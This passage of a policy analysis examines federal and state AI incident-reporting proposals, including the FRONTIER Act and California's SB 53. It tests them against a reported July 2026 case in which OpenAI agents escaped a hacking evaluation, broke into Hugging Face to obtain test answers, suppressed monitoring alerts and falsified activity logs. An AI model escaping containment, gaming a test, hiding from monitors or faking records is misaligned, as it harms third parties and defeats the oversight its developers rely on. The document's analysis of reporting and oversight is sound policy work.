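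The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, a final one would lapse after 90 days unless renewed, and the developer could demand a hearing. This would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. Developers would gain due process that Anthropic did not get in June. They would also be reporting incidents to the department that could suspend their models, which is a good reason to make reporting mandatory.

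The bill has no whistleblower chapter, but Bullock notes that state laws, including California's, already protect people who report violations of federal law. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore report a breach of the bill's mandatory duty as a federal violation, which would not be possible if the duty were replaced by a voluntary federal channel.

| | OpenAI, March 2025 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
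|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Required for "deployed models" | Required, including internal use | Required, including internal use |
| Deadline | None | None given | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | None given | CAISI; states that opt in | Under Secretary of Commerce; states that opt in |
| Maximum fine | None | No amount given | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
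| Outside audit | None | Yearly | Every six months, large developers | Yearly for large developers; assessments at least every six months for the largest |
| State law | Overridden for participants | Overridden once the federal framework is in place | Overridden for three years | Overridden with no end date |

### What Section 9 would take from the states

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the provision is aimed at laws like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. This is close to the one-to-one exchange Bullock had asked for.

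The word "new" does not fit that aim very well, because SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. If "new" means imposed after the federal law passes, the law would preempt only later state laws, and SB 53 would survive. If it means going beyond the federal duties, a state could keep an identical duty, as it can with car brakes. The sponsors evidently intend to preempt all three state laws, but judges start from the text, and a developer that stopped reporting to California because of a summary would be taking a risk.

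The preemption also covers more developers than the federal duties do. The duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while Section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size. Its clause on reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", so a state could not require the maker of a small biology model to report that somebody had used it to make a toxin. Federal law would not require it either. Newsom cited the danger of small specialized models as a reason for vetoing SB 1047.

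The mismatch could grow because the Under Secretary may issue regulations that raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but cannot lower them. Each increase would release some developers from federal duties while Section 9 continued to protect them from state ones.

The section does not expressly preempt the kind of state rule that developers have most reason to fear. Newsom's experts recommended in November that California gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, which is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report. A court might still strike that power down for conflicting with the Commerce Secretary's powers. The bill would expressly stop California from requiring its own incident reports, which burden developers little and are far less disruptive than a shutdown order.

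### Preemption before the federal office exists

Section 9 has no starting date, so it would bind states as soon as the president signed the bill. The federal duties would start later. Developers must report through a channel that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up. Frameworks and audits would be required after a year, and assessments by verification organizations would be required a year after the first organization with room for clients is licensed.

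For up to six months, a developer that lost control of a model might have no duty to tell the state or federal government, unless the danger was imminent enough to require the 24-hour report to the police. Agencies also miss deadlines. Congress ordered the federal rule on cyberattack reports in 2022, and it is still not in force. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects to preempting state law before the federal government has the capacity to replace it, and the FRONTIER Act's timetable supports that objection. The June draft has the same gap, which could last for up to a sixth of its three-year exchange.

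Bullock replies to skeptics of federal capacity that it will never exist unless Congress starts building it. He expects serious AI regulation to need the federal government's resources and thinks an agency cannot acquire expertise in days or months. This is a strong argument for passing the federal duties early, but it gives no reason to suspend state reports in the meantime, since developers can send the same facts to California until the federal office opens.

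### Ceiling or floor

On November 19 Trahan outlined a revision that would make the FRONTIER Act a floor instead of a ceiling, overriding only state laws less strict than the federal one. California could then keep or add tougher rules. The drafters will need to compare laws duty by duty. New York's law, for example, has the same reporting deadline as the bill but a narrower list of incidents, and its $3 million fine for a repeat offense is higher than the federal fine for any single day.

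Developers can fairly object that a floor gives them federal duties and no relief, but the objection is weaker for incident reports because the states have written relief into their own laws. The FRONTIER Act covers every incident on SB 53's list and sets a shorter deadline, so California's Office of Emergency Services could designate it and accept federal reports in place of state ones. New York would require a copy of the federal report. Illinois would waive its whole act if the federal audits were equivalent, and the FRONTIER Act's annual audit closely resembles the Illinois one. One report and one audit might therefore satisfy all three states without preemption.

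That solution depends on the consent of three state offices and would not stop a fourth state from setting different rules. A ceiling's main benefit to a developer is protection from future laws. As with the patchwork argument of 2025, that protection matters much more for rules on how a company trains or releases a model than for incident reports. State legislators such as Utah's Doug Fiefia accept a federal lead on catastrophic risk but intend to keep legislating until one exists.

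On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not need a license, which would encourage them to compete by being lenient, as Bullock fears. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary could act first and defend the order afterward. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Anthropic had not asked for relief from state law in March 2025.

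H.R. 9925 will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it by then. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, which improves the prospects of a federal floor that states could exceed. But a bill will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature. Trahan needs Obernolte to keep the bill bipartisan, but he has long favored preemption and supported the failed moratorium of 2025. In March, the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and an Under Secretary who writes binding rules for developers would come close to being one.

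### A drafting checklist

Whichever version returns, nine terms will decide whether the government hears about the incidents that companies would rather hide.

1. **Trigger.** Require a report of stolen weights or loss of control even if nobody is hurt, because SB 53 waits for an injury. Define loss of control, which neither House bill does. A company could otherwise argue that an agent it stopped after an hour was never out of control. The October guidance's definition of a control incident, significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits, is a usable start.

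2. **Internal models.** Cover models that the company has not released, and avoid the phrase "deployed models". The FRONTIER Act covers internal use but counts a model as frontier only after its training passes 10^26 operations. An agent that escaped earlier in the same training run would fall outside the definition, so the duty should begin when the run does.

3. **Deadline.** Allow 72 hours, starting when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, as New York and Illinois do. Both House bills still start the 24-hour limit for imminent danger at discovery, and the same test should apply there. Require developers to keep the logs of what their agents did, since a company that avoids collecting facts may never reach a reasonable belief.

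4. **Recipient.** Name one federal office, fund it, and have it send each report to the affected states automatically. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, states might be unable to receive reports or sue.

5. **Confidentiality.** Exempt incident reports from public records requests and keep them out of lawsuits, as Congress did for reports of cyberattacks. The FRONTIER Act exempts the verification organizations' assessments from the Freedom of Information Act but not the incident reports, whose secrecy would depend on that law's general exceptions. Protect only the report itself. The June draft would forbid any government to use information volunteered to CAISI to regulate the activity concerned, with no stated exception for facts that an investigator finds independently.

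6. **Penalty.** Fine companies by the day, because a single $1 million fine barely changes a large developer's calculation. Then reduce the fine for a company that comes forward late but before anyone finds out. Otherwise a company that has hidden an incident for 200 days faces up to $200 million for confessing and has every reason to keep quiet. The Federal Aviation Administration gives airlines similar credit for disclosing first.

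7. **Loss of relief for silence.** Make a developer that conceals an incident forfeit its protection from state law. Both House bills protect every developer, including one that breaks the federal reporting rule. Congress could let states enforce their own reporting and audit laws against a company for five years after a court finds that it hid an incident.

8. **Order of commencement.** Suspend state reporting duties only after the federal office has certified that its channel is open and it has staff to read what arrives. If the office later stops taking reports, the state duties should resume without a new act of Congress.

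9. **Expiry.** End the relief on the day the federal duty ends, as the June draft does and the FRONTIER Act, with no expiry for either, does not. Protection for information already shared should outlast both. The June draft's confidentiality clause for CAISI sits in a section that terminates after three years, so a company that confided in the office in the second year could find its disclosures unprotected in the fourth.

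## Testing each arrangement on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were trying to get the answers to the test, and no human had told them to break in. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack. The agents accessed some internal data and credentials, but nobody was hurt.

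The incident is a hard test for any reporting arrangement because it began inside a company, partly with an unreleased model that outsiders could not monitor. It is also unusually well documented. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unsanctioned message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
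| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After a second alert, staff find that an intruder has taken control of an internal system, and take it offline |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to check on its own data |
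| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own infrastructure |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

### Who found out first

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and published the first account of it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous agents, but the company did not yet know which model had powered them. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had powered the agents.

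OpenAI identified its agents as the cause nine days after the break-in began and one day after the July 19 alert. That alert detected agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company describes as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Staff investigating the alert found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI system in its own evidence.

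OpenAI found the agents in its own network but needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect them with the attack, which explains why two accounts seem to conflict. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes to OpenAI the claim that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

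The company concedes that some signals before July could have triggered a faster response, and that the leaders in charge of incident response did not realize at the time that the agents were cooperating.

### Which officials heard, and why

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement as a victim, without knowing who the attacker was, before disclosing it publicly on July 16. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the FBI already knew of the attack when OpenAI noticed it.

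OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its own announcement, according to one anonymous source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had been briefed by July 23, a White House official confirmed in Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The statement, repeated in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, doesn't identify the authorities.

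None of these accounts mentions a legal duty to tell anyone. OpenAI did have a practical reason to do so, because the White House had recently told it to pause the release of more powerful models. The administration later withdrew that restriction, but a company in that position would want to deliver bad news itself.

The public record does not show whether CAISI or California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) received a report. OpenAI's account of its first response mentions Hugging Face, outside lawyers, security consultants and two research groups, but no government agency. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. OpenAI could still have sent a report voluntarily.

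Other officials had to ask for information. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Sam Altman on July 31, ten days after the announcement, to request a briefing. A group of state attorneys general sent their own letter on August 4 (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### What each arrangement would have required

Suppose each arrangement had been in force that summer, the offices it depends on had been open, and OpenAI had taken the steps needed to qualify.

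| Arrangement | Report due? | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 proposal | No | None | Commerce Department, if OpenAI chose to tell it | None |
| OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom | None to California; perhaps one under the EU Code | None in the letter | European Commission's AI Office, if the Code applied | None from California |
| SB 53 as written | No, according to Cal OES | August 4, had it applied | Cal OES | Up to $1 million |
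| OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint | Arguable | None given | None given | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount |
| FRONTIER Act | Almost certainly | July 23, or July 8 if the evidence of July 5 was enough | Under Secretary of Commerce; states that opted in | Up to $1 million a day |

The arrangements in the first two rows would have made no practical difference. OpenAI had already done what both proposals require of a company, so it would have qualified for relief under either, and California would still have learned what it did. Supporters of the exchange can fairly say that the state would have lost nothing in this case by giving up SB 53's incident reports.

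California might also have lost the duty to send Cal OES internal-use summaries. This is the only part of SB 53 through which the state could have learned about the research model before the attack, and only if OpenAI had assessed the model. The March proposal could have displaced the duty altogether, and under the letter California would have treated OpenAI as having met it.

OpenAI's blueprint would cover incidents "involving deployed models". A research model that was never meant for release carried out most of the attack. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two as unreleased. A regulator could therefore argue that the incident involved a deployed model. OpenAI could answer that the copies under test ran with reduced safeguards and were not the product its customers use. If the research model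 had acted alone, no report would have been due.

Only the FRONTIER Act would clearly have required a report, assuming the models passed its computing threshold, which is very likely. By July 20, OpenAI had enough facts to reasonably believe that it had lost control of its models, which would have started the 72-hour reporting period. It arguably had enough on July 5, when staff found that an intruder had taken control of an internal system. This is because they had traced an earlier alert on that system to agents in a hacking test. In that case, a report would have been due on July 8, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had said nothing until its announcement on July 21, the fine could have reached about $13 million.

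A report on July 8 probably would not have stopped the attack. The tests had already resumed, and an official would have had three days to read the report, understand it and persuade OpenAI to halt them. The Commerce Secretary could have ordered a halt only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Still, OpenAI would have had to explain to somebody outside the company why it had restarted the tests.

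It is also unclear whose knowledge starts the deadline. In late May, one internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know what the agents were doing. If a team's knowledge counts as the company's, the first report was due around May 29. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, a developer has a reason to keep them uninformed. Congress could settle this by counting the knowledge of any employee responsible for testing, security or safety.

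### The words in SB 53 that left it out

The attack caused no injury or catastrophe, so it could count only under SB 53's fourth category, in which a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The law probably does not expressly exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running, although KQED reported that it does. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI designed the test to draw out hacking skills on set tasks and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. They thought the deception was arguable and the requirement of catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet. They called the law's coverage unclear, whereas Cal OES found that the law did not cover the incident.

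They wrote in July, and Snow testified on August 10. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates both OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation to August 26. According to Mission Local, the investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That is much better evidence of deception than anyone outside OpenAI had when Cal OES announced its view. OpenAI's report also called the agents' hacking ability a "critical shift in the security landscape", which a state lawyer could quote when arguing about catastrophic risk.

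The state may still have been right that no report was due, since one break-in with limited damage did far less harm than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Collecting reports on all of them would leave officials little time for the serious ones. But under this definition, officials need a detailed investigation to decide whether a company owes them a short notice. The attack fits the October federal guidance's definition of a control incident much more easily, though reporting under that guidance is voluntary.

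Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. New York's and Illinois's laws would probably not have helped, since they use the same four categories as SB 53.

### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring for serious events during training and evaluation, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

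Monitoring is the right thing to ask for, because OpenAI could not report an attack it had not noticed. But even a developer with perfect monitoring would not have to report an event like this one to the state unless the legislature also changed the list of reportable incidents.

Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new costs could form a regulatory "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made a similar argument to Newsom a year earlier. Few start-ups train models above SB 53's threshold, which weakens both arguments. Kimura accepted that the rules might be needed anyway.

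### The state's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September. His office served a subpoena that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), although IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts it in October. On November 16 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

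The suit does not depend on SB 53's reporting rule. One claim uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping while it assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls. The other claim is for public nuisance, which lets the state act against conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

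Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that some may have been minor. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the total is higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

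The state also complains that it has had few details. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, citing CyberScoop, quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had added, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

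Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two companies, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. A court could instead count, for example, each person a misleading statement reached, which could make the total very large. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to how the company operates. Such an order could affect OpenAI far more than a fine, as losing its permits did for Cruise.

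Bonta also had leverage from before the attack. OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. That was also an exchange, but the state got enforceable promises in return for its approval.

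The suit should worry people who want more reports, because part of the complaint relies on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October admission that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed this disadvantage of candor, which McGregor described.

### Whether voluntary disclosure worked

OpenAI did much that no law has been shown to require. It told Hugging Face the day it made the connection and the public the day after. If it briefed the administration before then, it did so ahead of the July 23 deadline that the FRONTIER Act would most plausibly have set. Its technical report contains far more than SB 53's short form requires. KQED notes that on July 20 OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, apparently before anyone else had exposed it, in which another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted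 on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic and Meta announced failures of their own soon afterward.

But by July 20 OpenAI had little chance of keeping the Hugging Face attack secret. Hugging Face had gone public, law enforcement was involved, and Hugging Face's evidence included the address of an OpenAI system. So q in the earlier formula was close to 1, and a company that only compares costs would have come forward too. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if nobody else knew.

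In a more revealing incident in May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and the public learned of the company's role from Reuters in September, according to Mission Local. Together with the gap between 80 incidents and the smaller number disclosed, this suggests that voluntary disclosure left a lot out. It does not prove concealment, because OpenAI was still reviewing months of agents' activity and may not have known about some incidents or may have thought them too trivial to announce.

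OpenAI also decided what outsiders could examine. METR and Redwood Research studied the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked. Rep. Casar's office objected that investigators had only six days of supervised access. A company that volunteers for outside review can reasonably limit it, but a regulator would first ask how well the safeguards and the response had worked.

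The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents for days without realizing that they have attacked another company. A duty to report that starts at discovery has no effect during that time. The incident doesn't show that a reporting duty would have prevented the attack. It also can't show how often developers stay silent, because nobody knows how many have had similar failures and not disclosed them. Since the attack, major AI companies have signed a White House agreement on responsible development, which NPR describes as nonbinding.

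### Whether the lawsuit would have survived preemption

Both of Bonta's claims rest on laws that apply to all businesses. Most proposed forms of preemption target laws about AI, so the suit would probably have survived them, though this is arguable.

OpenAI's March 2025 proposal poses the greatest threat to the suit. Preemption of "state regulations that focus on frontier model security" would not affect a general unfair competition law. But Lehane also wanted liability protections beyond preemption, and Congress could have written them broadly enough to stop a nuisance claim over an escaped agent. To preserve such suits, the statute would need to say so.

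The proposal in the August 2025 letter would not have changed California's courts or general laws, but it could have given OpenAI a defense. In 1999 the California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that legislators have clearly permitted, and a state statute provides that nothing done under express statutory authority is a nuisance. Treating OpenAI as compliant with a reporting law would not permit it to test models without adequate safeguards. But if California later adopted rules on containing models during testing, a company the state treated as compliant with those rules could argue that it had permission.

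OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would override state laws that address the same frontier safety risks as the federal framework. OpenAI could have argued that this includes nuisance law when a state uses it to challenge the company's testing practices. The draft Great American AI Act is clearer on this point because it would preserve laws of general application.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would not expressly bar either of Bonta's claims, but it could limit the remedies the state won. An order that made OpenAI hire an auditor or report incidents to California would look much like the requirements Section 9 forbids. If the order instead stopped certain tests, OpenAI could point out that the bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend dangerous models under set conditions. It could then argue, using the reasoning that defeated Alexis Geier's suit against Honda, that a state judge was interfering with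 a choice Congress had left to a federal official. A court might well reject that argument, as the Supreme Court rejected a similar one in the Mazda seat belt case.

Even if a bill expressly preserved these suits, they would not replace incident reports. Attorneys general in Iowa and Alabama, states without a frontier AI law, could question OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face because Hugging Face had published an account of it. Officials can subpoena details of an incident they know about, but they will seldom think to do so for one they haven't heard of.
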